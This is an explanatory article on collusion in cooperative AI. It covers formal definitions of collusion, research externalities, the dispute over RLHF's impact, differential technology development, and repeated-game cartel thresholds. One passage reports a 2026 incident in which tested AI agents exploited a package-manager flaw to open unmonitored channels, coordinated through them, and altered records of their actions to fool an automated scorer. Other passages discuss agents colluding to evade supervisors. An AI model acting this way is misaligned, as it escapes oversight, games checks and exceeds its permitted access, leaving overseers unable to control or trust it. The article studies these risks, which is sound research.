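# Collusion externalities and differential progress in cooperative AI

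## What cooperation, collusion and research externalities are

Cooperative AI is a research field that aims to make AI systems, and the people and organisations that use them, better at working together. Some of its findings also make AI systems better at working together against outsiders, e.g., to keep prices high or to evade their human supervisors. This unwanted gain is a collusion externality. Differential progress here means advancing beneficial cooperation relative to collusion and coercion.

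Everyday cases of cooperation and collusion look much alike. Two software agents that share a programming job, with one writing the code and the other checking it, finish sooner than either would alone, and the customer gains too. Two petrol stations on the same road can also gain by cooperating. If neither owner undercuts the other, both earn more on every litre, but drivers pay more. In both cases, each party needs roughly the same things, some idea of what the other will do and some reason to rely on it. The difference is that the petrol stations' arrangement harms the drivers. They are the excluded party, meaning the people whom a cooperative arrangement affects but who have no part in it.

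### Cooperative intelligence

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed a field called cooperative AI, which studies situations in which agents could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. Cooperation here means agents acting together to improve their joint welfare. "Joint" covers only the agents who cooperate, so the definition leaves open what happens to everyone else. The paper also distinguishes cooperative AI, which concerns "horizontal" relations between several parties whose preferences all count, from AI alignment, which concerns a "vertical" relation between a machine and the person it serves. A pricing agent that obeys its owner perfectly may therefore still collude against the owner's customers.

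Cooperative intelligence has four elements. Understanding is the ability to take into account the consequences of actions and others' likely behaviour, beliefs and preferences, as when a self-driving car judges whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed it. Communication is the ability to exchange information that others can interpret and believe, such as a car's warning to the vehicles behind it about debris on the road. Commitment is the ability to make a promise or threat credible. A commitment device, such as a contract, does this by binding whoever makes the promise or threat. Norms and institutions are the shared rules, from informal customs to courts of law, that give members of a group reasons to cooperate.

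The petrol stations face a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example of a mixed-motive game (one in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict). In Dafoe and colleagues' version, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 1.5 and leaves the other with −0.5. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so two self-interested players end up with 0 each. If one of them can commit to cooperating if and only if the other does, both can get 1. This commitment is plainly good if "cooperate" means cleaning a shared river, but if it means keeping petrol prices high, the same commitment with the same payoffs produces a cartel, and the game does not include the drivers.

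A system's cooperative capability is its ability to bring about cooperation, and its cooperative propensity is its tendency to cooperate when it can. Two station owners may know how to fix a price and never do it, while two others may try at every opportunity but be too clumsy to hide it. The distinction affects which remedies work. Closing an unapproved message channel may be enough to stop agents that are eager to collude but bad at it. It would do little against agents that can hide signals in ordinary text, so a supervisor would have to rely on better monitoring or on the agents' lack of inclination to collude.

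### What counts as collusion

Researchers do not agree on a definition of collusion. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) use the word for undesirable cooperation between AI systems. They acknowledge that it generally refers more narrowly to secretive cooperation between two or more parties at the expense of others, often in breach of a law, rule or ethical standard. However, AI systems may not fit the narrower definition. It is hard to ascribe an intention to a simple trading algorithm, and existing law may not cover what such algorithms do. AI systems may also collude without competing interests to overcome, because they share a goal that people do not want them to pursue.

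Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues (2023), in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, offered a formal definition that contains no word like "undesirable". Their setting is a partially observable stochastic game, a model in which several agents act repeatedly and each sees only part of the situation. According to Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, they left out secrecy because the harm exists whether or not the agents hide, and intention because they did not want to assume that artificial systems have any. What remains is who gains and who loses. Let $\pi$ be the behaviour of all the agents taken together, and let

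$$U^k(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r^k_t\right]$$

be the total reward that agent $k$ can expect under it, where $r^k_t$ is the agent's reward at time $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. A new pattern of behaviour $\pi'$ is weakly collusive relative to a baseline $\pi$ if there are at least two colluders and at least one victim, nobody is both, every colluder does better under $\pi'$ than under $\pi$, and every victim does worse. For strong collusion, $\pi$ and $\pi'$ must in addition both be Nash equilibria, i.e., states from which no agent can gain by changing its own behaviour alone.

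Suppose two petrol stations each sell 1,000 litres a day at a margin of 5 cents and so earn 50 euros each. At a margin of 9 cents, each sells 900 litres and earns 81 euros, while drivers pay 4 cents more per litre. Both stations gain and the drivers lose, so the high price is weakly collusive relative to the low one. If one station could undercut the other by a cent and sell 1,600 litres at a margin of 8 cents, it would earn 128 euros that day, so the high price is not an equilibrium if the stations compete only once. It can become one if they compete daily and each expects the other to answer a price cut with a price war. Equilibrium is harder to check with language models, so *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) tests only for weak collusion, using the same game without the secret tools as its baseline.

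Rose and colleagues object that the definition needs a utility for every agent, and it is unclear whether language models have coherent utilities. They also object to fixed roles, since an agent may be a colluder at one moment and a victim at the next. Their own definition requires that the members of a group communicate, directly or indirectly, and then take harmful actions. They wanted to require that the communication caused the actions, but testing this means rerunning events with messages removed, which an observer often cannot do, so they require only a correlation. Their definition still depends on the judgement that Foxabbott and colleagues tried to avoid, because an outside party, such as the platform's operator, decides which actions are harmful. In practice, it is close to "undesirable cooperation" with an added requirement of communication.

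Dictionaries offer a much shorter definition, on which collusion is a secret agreement. Three cases bring out how far the candidates diverge.

| Case | Undesirable cooperation | Insiders gain and outsiders lose | Secret agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends plan a surprise party | No, unless the guest hates parties | No, unless the guest hates parties | Yes |
| Sellers form a price cartel | Yes | Yes, relative to competition | Only if they hide it |
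| AI companies agree to slow down | Depends on one's view of AI risk | Depends on whose losses count, and when | Not if they announce it |

The dictionary definition of collusion as secret agreement is both too broad and too narrow. It covers friends who plan a surprise party, though hardly anyone would say that they collude. It leaves out cartels that announce their agreement, even though they harm buyers as much as those that conceal it. It also leaves out tacit collusion, a category recognised in law and economics, in which the parties never communicate. Hammond and colleagues point to the German petrol market, where stations began to adopt adaptive pricing algorithms in 2017 and margins rose by 28% in places with two competing stations. They regard this as strong evidence that the algorithms adapted their strategies to collude, which would mean that drivers paid cartel prices without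 any agreement between the stations.

A slowdown is the most contested case. Competition authorities have good reason to suspect rival firms that agree to hold back their products, and *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes collusion in human markets as typically illegal. But someone who thinks that a race to build more capable AI endangers everybody will call the agreement cooperation. Under the formal definition, the answer can depend on how much the customer discounts the future, even if the companies behave identically. Suppose that the companies all gain by saving on research, and that the delay deprives a customer of one unit of benefit this year and one next year but spares the customer an expected loss of five units ten years from now. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, the customer loses 1.9 units and gains about 1.7, so the agreement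 is collusive. With a factor of 0.95, the customer loses 1.95 units and gains about 3.0, so the agreement is not collusive against this customer.

The utility-based definition is also too broad. For example, a monitoring model might detect another AI agent hacking a data centre and alert a human auditor, who shuts the agent down. If the monitor is rewarded for this, it and the auditor both gain and the agent loses, which meets every condition for weak collusion. Two friends also meet these conditions if they improve a business plan together and their competitors lose as a result. Most people would regard the shutdown as oversight and the business plan as fair competition. Excluding such cases requires deciding which losses matter, which is again a judgement about what is desirable.

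Secrecy still has serious defenders as a criterion for collusion, and the dispute sharpened in 2026 after AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Rose and colleagues describe how the agents exploited a flaw in a package manager to build unmonitored channels among themselves, then coordinated through them. Many commentators called this collusion. But METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found only rare and weak signs in the agents' records that they were trying to avoid detection by humans. Agents did try to alter records of their actions, but the investigators interpreted this as an attempt to fool an automated scorer.

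Defenders of the dictionary sense of collusion argue that a wish to conceal separates agents on a hidden message board from agents that openly share a coding task. The secrecy criterion also helps classify the monitoring model's behavior. The model cooperates with the misbehaving agent if it keeps quiet and with the human if it reports, but only keeping quiet requires it to hide something from one of them, provided it tells the agent about the report. However, a rule that forbids secrecy must specify what agents have to disclose. No human can read everything, a fixed list leaves gaps, and agents could game an instruction to report whatever is surprising. A more modest argument is that humans can still shut AI systems down, so the most dangerous unwanted cooperation would have to be secret and the rival definitions would mostly cover the same events. If METR and Redwood Research are right,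 the attack on Hugging Face was harmful but did not fit the description of secret, unwanted cooperation.

Hammond and colleagues' broad definition of collusion is the most useful for judging the side effects of research. A project that makes open or tacit cartels easier also does harm, which a definition based on secrecy would miss. The drawback is that anyone using the broad definition has to say whom the cooperation harms and why that harm should count. *Back-fire Risks*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's course on the field, likewise teaches that there is no clear-cut technical distinction between cooperation and collusion.

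### Externalities and differential progress

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who did not choose it. A paper mill that empties its waste into a river lowers the catch of a fishery downstream. The mill's owner does not pay for the lost fish, so he has little reason to consider them when deciding how much paper to make. Research can also have externalities. A team may develop a method for teaching AI agents to make credible promises to each other in trade negotiations, and somebody else may later use it to hold a cartel together. The project's collusion externality is the resulting gain in AI systems' ability to collude. AI safety researchers have long worried about a related side effect, the capabilities externality, which is the gain in a model's general ability that safety research produces.

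The underlying problem is more commonly called "dual use". The term comes from Cold War export controls on goods with both civilian and military purposes, and people now apply it to any technology that can both help and harm. "Externality" is more exact here because it refers to a particular project's effects on people who had no say in it.

Differential progress is a way to respond to such effects without stopping research altogether. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea in 2002 as "differential technological development", by which he meant slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that reduce danger. The order in which technologies arrive matters. The Cooperative AI Foundation illustrates this with cars and seat belts, since the number of traffic deaths depends partly on whether seat belts come into use before or after fast cars. It also notes the difficulty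 that, before the first accidents, few people could have foreseen how important seat belts would be.

Researchers have worried about the downsides of cooperation research almost since the field began. In late 2019 Jesse Clifton published *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda on preventing catastrophic failures of cooperation between powerful AI systems. Section 2.5 briefly discusses how the work might backfire. A better technical understanding of credible commitment might make threats more effective and more likely, and idealised models of rational behaviour might do more harm than good if people applied them naively, as some critics think happened in Cold War strategy. A year later Dafoe and colleagues gave the subject its own section. They distinguished between harm to excluded parties, greater ability to coerce as a by-product, and the ways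 cooperation itself depends on coercion and competition. They also asked whether researchers could identify capabilities that are disproportionately useful for cooperation.

Clifton and Sammy Martin, then a doctoral student at King's College London, took up that question in *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI*, a Cooperative AI Foundation seminar on 10 March 2022. They argued that the foundation should concentrate on skills that robustly improve social welfare and avoid those that are "dangerously dual-use". They called this aim "differential progress on cooperative intelligence" and presented early work on how to define and measure it. According to the foundation's course material, what such progress would look like in practice is a difficult question without a clear answer.

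## How to count the side effects of a research project

To find out whether a project favours cooperation over collusion, someone has to count its harms as well as its benefits. The project's researchers usually know most about what it could do, but they have little reason to look for the harms.

### Why researchers overlook side effects

If a method for making credible promises holds a cartel together, as in the previous section's example, it harms the cartel's customers, but the team that developed it still gets a paper, citations and perhaps its next grant. *Innovation in Technology Instead of Thinking?*, a study of academic research, describes two common standards for judging research, namely how much a researcher produces and how innovative the work is. The team can do well on both without thinking about the customers. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a guide to judging how research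 affects catastrophic risks from AI, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) therefore count a field's incentives among the indirect causes of accidents. They would check, among other things, whether researchers get any reward for safety work that does not also make AI more capable.

Companies face the same gap between private reward and public cost when they choose what to invent. When the two petrol stations of the previous section raised their margin from 5 to 9 cents, together they earned 62 euros more a day, and the drivers who still bought petrol paid 72 euros more. If a software company could build either a tool for keeping the price up or a tool for detecting the arrangement, the station owners would pay up to 62 euros a day for the pricing tool. The drivers would gain more than that from the detection tool, but a driver who buys 30 litres loses only 1.20 euros, and hardly anyone would pay or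 organise to get that back, so the company builds the pricing tool.

Economists treat this as a problem with the direction of innovation, not its amount. The usual argument for subsidising research is that inventors capture only part of the benefit of their inventions, so markets produce too few. A general subsidy would not help here, because it would support the pricing tool as much as the detection tool. The economist Daron Acemoglu has called the result distorted innovation. If some technologies harm outsiders more than others and developers ignore the difference, the market can produce the wrong mix of technologies even when total spending is right. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes limiting such harms as a job for governments that complements their job of correcting market failures. Nielsen (2024) describes a broader problem, which is how to align a liberal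 society's values and institutions, including its markets, with differential technology development, i.e., differential progress applied to technologies.

### Capabilities externalities

Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed a way to count a related side effect, the capabilities externality. They use "general capabilities" to mean, roughly, how accurate a model is on typical tasks and how well it reasons and plans a series of decisions. They consider greater capability neither good nor bad in itself. A more intelligent model makes fewer mistakes, but it can also do more damage if it has a harmful goal or a malicious user.

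They compare three models. Model A is the starting point. Model B does better than A on some measure of safety and has the same general capability. Model C also does better than A on safety, but it is more capable. B is clearly an improvement on A. It is much less clear whether C is, because its extra capability, which is the externality, may do more harm than its better safety score does good.

A researcher who tries to make a model more truthful can easily end up with model C. A model can become more truthful by becoming more accurate, better calibrated (its stated confidence more closely matches how often it is right) or more honest. Accuracy is a general capability, so Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty. They see a similar problem in training models on users' preferences, because users prefer smarter models and the training may mostly make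 the model smarter.

They advise safety researchers to improve the balance between safety and capability or, "so to speak, improve a safety-capabilities ratio", and more cautious researchers to try to avoid capabilities externalities altogether. A researcher would first measure how much a method improves safety, then check whether it also raises scores that track general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet (a standard test of image recognition) or reward in Atari video games.

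Hendrycks and Mazeika apply this to anomaly detection, the task of noticing unusual inputs or behaviour. Ordinary image classifiers that are more accurate on ImageNet also tend to be better at detecting anomalies. A method that only makes a classifier more accurate will therefore improve its anomaly detection too, but by no more than the field would have achieved by default as accuracy rose. Methods that improve anomaly detection with little change in accuracy count as differential progress.

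Some researchers object that they need more capable models to study certain long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many important problems do not require such models, and that safety researchers can wait for the rest of the field to advance capabilities and then use the results. They are also unconvinced by teams that want to race ahead because they trust their own motives. They doubt that any team could reliably keep a large lead, and even if one could, spending more on safety might reduce the risk further. The advice to wait assumes that others will advance capabilities anyway, and assumptions about what others will do are the hardest part of counting side effects.

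### From general capability to collusive ability

Hendrycks and Mazeika include cooperative AI among the research directions they recommend. They give it their highest rating for importance and neglectedness and their lowest for tractability. They want AI agents to become better at positive-sum games, in which all players can gain, but only if the research keeps its capabilities externalities within limits.

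A project can meet this condition and still help agents collude. For example, Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that researchers could build reputation systems for artificial agents. A system that records which agents have kept their promises may add nothing to anyone's general reasoning, so it would meet the condition. But cartel members could use it to find out who has been cheating.

A natural fix is to replace general capability with collusive ability. Model B is then better than model A at cooperating but not at colluding, while model C is better than model A at both. General capability can make a model safer or more dangerous, but collusion in Hammond and colleagues' sense is undesirable by definition, so a gain in collusive ability counts against a project. How much it counts is harder to settle, because the ability does harm only if agents use it. The ability is also difficult to measure,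 and a later section covers the statistical tests.

Suppose a group of AI agents scores 50 on a scale of beneficial cooperation and 25 on a scale of collusive ability (all numbers here are invented). A research project would add 10 points of cooperation and 3 points of collusion. This would raise the ratio of cooperation to collusion from 50/25 = 2.0 to 60/28 ≈ 2.14, which looks like differential progress. But if a point of collusion does four times as much harm as a point of cooperation does good, the project's net effect is 10 − (4 × 3) = −2. Now suppose that half of the cooperative gain and 80% of the collusive gain would have come anyway from other people's work. The project is then responsible for only 5 points of cooperation and 0.6 points of collusion, so its net effect is 5 − (4 × 0.6) = +2.6.

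A better ratio, a net benefit and a counterfactual benefit are three different tests, and a project can pass one and fail another. Let $C$ and $K$ be the present levels of cooperation and collusion, $\Delta C$ and $\Delta K$ the gains that follow the project, and $w$ the harm of one point of collusion relative to the good of one point of cooperation. Let $a$ and $b$ be the shares of $\Delta C$ and $\Delta K$ that would have occurred without the project.

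| Test | The project passes if | In the example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better ratio | $\Delta C/\Delta K > C/K$ | 3.33 > 2 | Pass |
| Net benefit | $\Delta C/\Delta K > w$ | 3.33 < 4 | Fail |
| Counterfactual benefit | $(1-a)\Delta C \,/\, (1-b)\Delta K > w$ | 8.33 > 4 | Pass |

The ratio test compares the project's mix of gains with the existing mix, but does not account for how much harm collusion does. A project can therefore improve the ratio and still make things worse. It can also lower the ratio and still do good overall. For example, if a point of collusion did only as much harm as a point of cooperation does good, a project that added 10 points of cooperation and 6 of collusion would have a net effect of +4, although the ratio would fall to about 1.94.

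The ratio also depends on where each scale sets its zero. If the designers of the collusion scale had put its zero 15 points higher, the same agents would score 10 instead of 25, and the original project would lower the ratio from 5.0 to about 4.6. Ratios of Celsius temperatures have the same problem, since 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. Moving the zero does not change the net effect, which is calculated only from the gains.

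Calculating the net effect requires choosing a value for $w$, which means judging how much the losses of excluded parties matter and how often agents would use their ability to collude. Using a single value also assumes that every point of collusion is equally harmful. If regulators could catch agents that score below 27 but not those above, the increase from 25 to 28 might do far more than 12 units of harm.

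The counterfactual test is the one that matters for a decision because it compares the world with the project to the world without it. It is also the easiest to bias, because a researcher who wants to go ahead will be tempted to believe that the benefits depend on the project and that the harms were inevitable. If half of the cooperative gain would have come anyway, the project does net harm when less than about 58% of the collusive gain would have come anyway. If the two shares are reversed, so that others would have produced 80% of the cooperative gain and half of the collusive gain, the net effect is 2 − 6 = −4.

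### The dispute over learning from human feedback

AI safety researchers have already argued at length about counterfactuals of this kind in the case of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers that people would rate highly. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his RLHF work from 2017 to 2020, done mostly at OpenAI, against critics who thought it had sped up the development of dangerous AI. He published the post about two months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a chatbot trained with RLHF.

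Christiano argued that researchers could make little progress on harder alignment problems until someone had built the basic solution and seen where it failed. More ambitious proposals also used many of the same techniques. As for side effects, he thought RLHF had so far mattered little to companies' profits, since simpler methods, such as training a model to imitate good answers, worked nearly as well. The more valuable RLHF became, the more likely it was that someone else would have developed it. In general, he expected safety research to contribute only a small part of capabilities progress, because few people do it and they are not trying to speed capabilities up.

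One critic, commenting on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, found this baffling so soon after the success of ChatGPT. The critic argued that RLHF was nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, and that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and had an effect comparable to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. The critic also did not accept that others would have done the same work, because no other capabilities-focused laboratory except Anthropic had set up its own RLHF training.

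Both sides looked for a comparison that would isolate the effect of RLHF, but neither of the two they discussed settled the matter. OpenAI had trained one version of its model, text-davinci-002, on highly rated answers without RLHF, and the next version, text-davinci-003, with it. Christiano thought the difference in quality was modest. He attributed ChatGPT's popularity mostly to its design as a conversational assistant that anyone could easily use, and to the public not having noticed how good earlier models already were. Other commenters pointed out that OpenAI might also have changed the training data or other methods between the two versions. The critic's best evidence was Sydney, Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot, which another commenter guessed had been trained without RLHF. The critic considered it commercially hopeless, but others replied that Microsoft might just have trained it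 badly.

Christiano and the critic came closer on the size of the effect once they agreed on what they were measuring. The critic put total investment in AI at 200 to 500 billion dollars, so 10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5%. Christiano was willing to accept that figure for ChatGPT as a whole. He guessed that such an increase would bring forward artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do) by one or two weeks. The critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought much of the money would go directly into building such systems. Christiano's "wild" guess for all his own work at OpenAI was a few days. These estimates are based on little more than personal judgement, but they showed where the two disagreed.

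Another commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF had either made no difference, because other people would have developed it anyway, or done harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano answered that doing something sooner or differently makes a difference even if it would have happened eventually, and that any harm had to be weighed against the benefits before calling the total negative. He was right on both points. A project's counterfactual effect includes changes to when and how something happens, as well as whether it happens at all.

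The critics had a good point about consistency, though. According to the first critic, people who worked on RLHF had earlier defended it by saying it would probably not have happened without them. If so, they could not also dismiss its harms as inevitable, unless they had reason to think the harms would have come sooner than the benefits. In the invented example, the result of +2.6 depends entirely on such a difference, between 50% and 80%, and anyone using these figures for a real project would need evidence for each.

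Christiano's reply also suggests a better way to count, which is to ask how much earlier the project makes a gain arrive rather than what share of it would have come anyway. Suppose the 10 points of cooperation do 10 units of good a year, and the 3 points of collusion do 12 units of harm a year. If the project brings the cooperation forward by three years and the collusion by one, it does 30 units of good and 12 of harm. If it brings the collusion forward by three years as well, the harm rises to 36 units.

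### Differential technology development

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) presents the idea in its title as a matter of timing. It starts with low-emission technologies, which limit climate change more if they arrive earlier. It proposes looking at a whole portfolio of technologies and asking whether delaying some and speeding up others would reduce a particular risk. It favors speeding up three kinds: safety technologies, which modify a risky technology to make it less harmful, as carbon capture does for a coal-fired power station; defensive technologies, which protect people against it; and substitutes, which replace it. In 2024 the same group published a peer-reviewed account under a new name, *Risk-sensitive innovation*.

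The harm that one project does depends on what else exists, so a funder who judges projects separately rather than as a portfolio can miss a good reason to delay one. If a tool for detecting collusion halved the harm of each point of collusion, from 4 to 2, the invented project's net effect would be 10 − 6 = +4 instead of −2. A funder who expected the tool in two years would have good reason to delay the project until then, even though it fails the net-benefit test today.

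Sandbrink and colleagues say that the approach requires the ability to foresee a technology's effects and to change when it arrives relative to other technologies. They conclude that both are "sometimes viable", and they do not offer the approach as a replacement for other ways of governing innovation. Section 5.3 of their paper, which is required reading in the Cooperative AI Foundation's course, covers the challenges of intervening in timing.

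One difficulty is the Collingridge dilemma. Sandberg explains in *Differential Technology Development* that the people whom a technology will affect rarely know about it when they could influence it most. By the time the harm is obvious, companies have invested in the product and users depend on it. Cooperative AI researchers face this dilemma because they would have to choose which tools to build against collusion before anyone has seen how advanced agents collude. Publication also can't be undone, whereas a withheld result can still be published later, so the Cooperative AI Foundation advises researchers to err on the side of caution.

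### Whether anyone can steer technology

Counting side effects would be pointless if nobody could change the course of technology. Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, takes this worry seriously. He discusses Bostrom's technology completion conjecture, according to which people will eventually acquire every important capability that technology makes possible, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops. Sandberg's survey of past bans gives the conjecture some support, since none of the bans he examined was completely effective. In the 1990s, for example, the United States government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption and largely failed, because anyone could copy the code. The international ban on blinding laser weapons, which came into force in 1998, has worked better, though militaries have developed dazzling weapons that may partly get around it.

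He finds that bans tend to work if the technology needs large and visible facilities, if few people want it, or if a single authority can decide and enforce. They tend to fail if many parties have strong incentives to develop the technology and can do so cheaply and out of sight. By these criteria, a ban on collusive ability in AI agents would be among the least promising, because the ability is a property of software and can be very profitable, and because many companies build agents.

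Still, the conjecture covers which technologies people will eventually have, but not the order in which they develop them. Sandberg points out that vaccines could have come before long sea voyages, and would then have prevented terrible epidemics in the Americas. He also finds that bans affect research and commercial development more than they affect technologies themselves, because researchers mostly work in the open and depend on funding and reputation. Funders of cooperative AI therefore have some influence over what their field produces, even if they have little over trading firms.

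Competition poses a harder problem. Allan Dafoe, who helped found the Cooperative AI Foundation and is another author of the 2022 paper, told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that "it's military economic competition that forces us through" the door a new technology opens. He was answering scholars who argue that technology opens the door but forces nothing on us. Once one group gains an advantage from a new technology, its rivals have to adopt it or lose out. History is therefore more than the sum of everyone's efforts, because the system can counteract an effort in any direction. After the Second World War, for instance, the economies of Germany and Japan returned to their prewar paths within a decade, despite the devastation. Similarly, if a research group withholds a method for making binding promises, a trading firm might develop it a few months later.

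Dafoe thinks that people who want to steer technology should look for places where their efforts would have a large and lasting effect. He criticises the view that citizens can reshape any technology if they stop believing it is inevitable, because he thinks it leads them to waste effort where competition will cancel it out. The petrol station example suggests where such places might be for collusion. Withholding the pricing tool would achieve little, since the station owners would pay somebody else to build it. Hardly anyone would pay for the detection tool, though, so funding it would probably bring it forward by years.

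## Why the abilities behind cooperation also serve collusion

Most research in cooperative AI is about general abilities, such as predicting what others will do or making promises they will believe, which can serve almost any group with a common interest. This makes them harder to classify than a pricing tool or a detection tool, each of which has one obvious use. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish three downsides: exclusion, coercive skill as a by-product, and cooperation's dependence on coercion and competition.

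### Exclusion, coercion and competition

Cryptocurrencies and hidden online marketplaces with reputation systems let criminals do business with strangers. Interest groups join forces to get a larger share of society's wealth without adding to it, which economists call rent seeking. A country that becomes more united can become a greater threat to its rivals. In other cases, cooperation does harm by removing useful competition. Rivalry makes people work harder and brings out information they would otherwise keep to themselves, so societies forbid students from sharing exam answers and firms from coordinating prices.

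Coercion means getting something from someone through threats or force. Unlike cooperation, it does not necessarily benefit everyone who takes part, but it requires many of the same skills. An agent that knows what another is afraid of losing can offer to protect it or threaten to destroy it. An agent that has learned to tell honest messages from deceptive ones can use that knowledge to make its own lies more convincing. *Cooperative AI*, an introductory post by someone who had worked in the field for almost a year, reports that its writer once thought the list of cooperative abilities "sounds dangerous" and still believes that deception, manipulation and extortion require the same ones.

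Cooperation often needs coercion too. A legal contract works because each party accepts that a court will punish it for breaking the terms, and most people want the state to hold more force than any of its citizens. Competition between groups can also support cooperation. Dafoe and colleagues think it plausible that such competition drove the major advances in cooperation in both biological and cultural evolution, so training AI agents in rival teams may be a good way to teach them to cooperate. But the agents would also learn to beat their rivals, and it may be hard to teach one skill without the other.

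### One condition for public goods and cartels

A short calculation from the theory of repeated games makes the overlap between cooperation and collusion exact. Suppose two players who will meet repeatedly have agreed to cooperate, and nobody will enforce the agreement. Each could follow grim trigger, a strategy of cooperating until someone defects and then defecting forever. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) explains that two players who both follow this strategy are in equilibrium if they care enough about the future.

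How much they must care depends on three payoffs. Let $c$ be what a player gets in each round of cooperation, $d$ what it gets in a round in which it cheats and the other does not, and $n$ what it gets in each round of punishment, with $d > c > n$. As before, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, so one unit in the next round is worth $\gamma$ today. A player that always cooperates gets $c + \gamma c + \gamma^2 c + \dots$, which adds up to $c/(1-\gamma)$. A player that cheats gets $d$ once and $n$ in every later round. Cooperating pays at least as well as cheating if

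$$\frac{c}{1-\gamma} \;\ge\; d + \frac{\gamma n}{1-\gamma}.$$

Multiplying both sides by $1-\gamma$ and rearranging gives

$$\gamma \;\ge\; \frac{d-c}{d-n}.$$

The fraction on the right is the critical discount factor. It is high if cheating is very tempting, and low if the punishment is harsh.

Suppose two towns on the same lake agree to treat their sewage. Each gets a payoff of 3 a year if both do so and 1 if neither does. If only one treats its sewage, it gets 0, while the other saves the expense, still has fairly clean water and gets 5. The critical discount factor is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5, so the agreement can last if each town values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's.

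Now suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs nothing to make. At a price of $p$, buyers want $10-p$ units. The sellers' joint revenue is highest at a price of 5, when they sell 5 units for 25 in total, or 12.5 each. A seller who charges slightly less than 5 wins all the customers and earns almost 25. If this sets off a price war, the price falls to zero and both earn nothing. The critical discount factor is (25 − 12.5)/(25 − 0), which is again 0.5. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, derives the same threshold for any two identical sellers who split the market equally, whatever the demand.

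| | Two towns treat their sewage | Two sellers charge 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperating ($c$) | 3 | 12.5 |
| Cheating ($d$) | 5 | 25 |
| Punishment ($n$) | 1 | 0 |
| Critical discount factor | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The same, if cheating goes unnoticed for two rounds | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Effect on outsiders | None | Buyers lose 37.5 |

Buyers' losses follow from the demand curve. At a price of zero, they take 10 units and pay 50 less than they would have been willing to pay. At a price of 5, they pay only 12.5 less than they would have been willing to, so the higher price leaves them 37.5 worse off. The sellers gain 25 of that. Nobody gains the other 12.5, because buyers now go without 5 units that they wanted and that would have cost nothing to make.

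Whether an agreement is stable depends only on the players' own payoffs, so the buyers' loss does not affect it. The towns and the sellers need the same skill, which is keeping to an agreement that each could profit from breaking. Engel and Zhurakhovska (2011), in *Oligopoly as a Socially Embedded Dilemma*, likewise describe competition between sellers as a prisoner's dilemma in which charging the monopoly price is cooperation and undercutting is defection. The sellers' agreement counts as collusion only because it harms buyers, who have no part in it.

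Conitzer and Oesterheld give an example in which undercutting harms the public. Two AI agents jointly provide a service that is only as good as its weaker part. Each chooses a quality from 0 to 7 for its part and cares mostly about the overall quality, but gets a small bonus for choosing the lower one. If both choose 7, each gets 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 10, the other then does better by dropping to 5, and so on until both choose 0 and get 2. People would want these agents to learn to stop undercutting each other on quality, even though they would want sellers to keep undercutting each other on price.

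Monitoring helps both kinds of agreement. Suppose the other player notices cheating only after two rounds. The cheater then gets $d$ twice before the punishment starts, and the condition becomes

$$\gamma^2 \;\ge\; \frac{d-c}{d-n}.$$

With a delay of two rounds, the threshold discount factor rises to $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$ for both the towns and the sellers. Ivaldi and colleagues give the threshold for two sellers as $(1/2)^{1/T}$, where $T$ is the delay in rounds. If the players have a discount factor of 0.6, neither agreement can last with a two-round delay, but both can if a tool shortens the delay to one round.

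The two thresholds can diverge when circumstances change. With three sellers, each gets a third of the profit but can still take all of it by undercutting, so the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.67. For a public good, adding participants can lower the threshold. If each town that treats its sewage pays 1 and gives every town on the lake, including itself, a benefit of 0.6, the threshold is 0.67 with two towns and 0.33 with three. But this difference comes from the situation, not the agents' abilities, so it does not help a researcher whose method will be used in both kinds of situation.

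Frequent interaction also makes agreements easier to sustain. According to Ivaldi and colleagues, the United States government has bought vaccines in bulk to undo collusion, because large, rare auctions make cheating more profitable and retaliation slower. Pricing software has the opposite effect. A seller who values money a year from now at 95% of its value today has a daily discount factor of about 0.9999, far above any threshold in the table. Impatience will therefore seldom prevent a cartel between agents that can change their prices every day. Such a cartel is more likely to fail because its members cannot settle on a price, cannot tell whether somebody has cheated, or do not expect the arrangement to last. Better cooperative abilities can help with all three problems.

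### Whether harm to outsiders holds cooperators back

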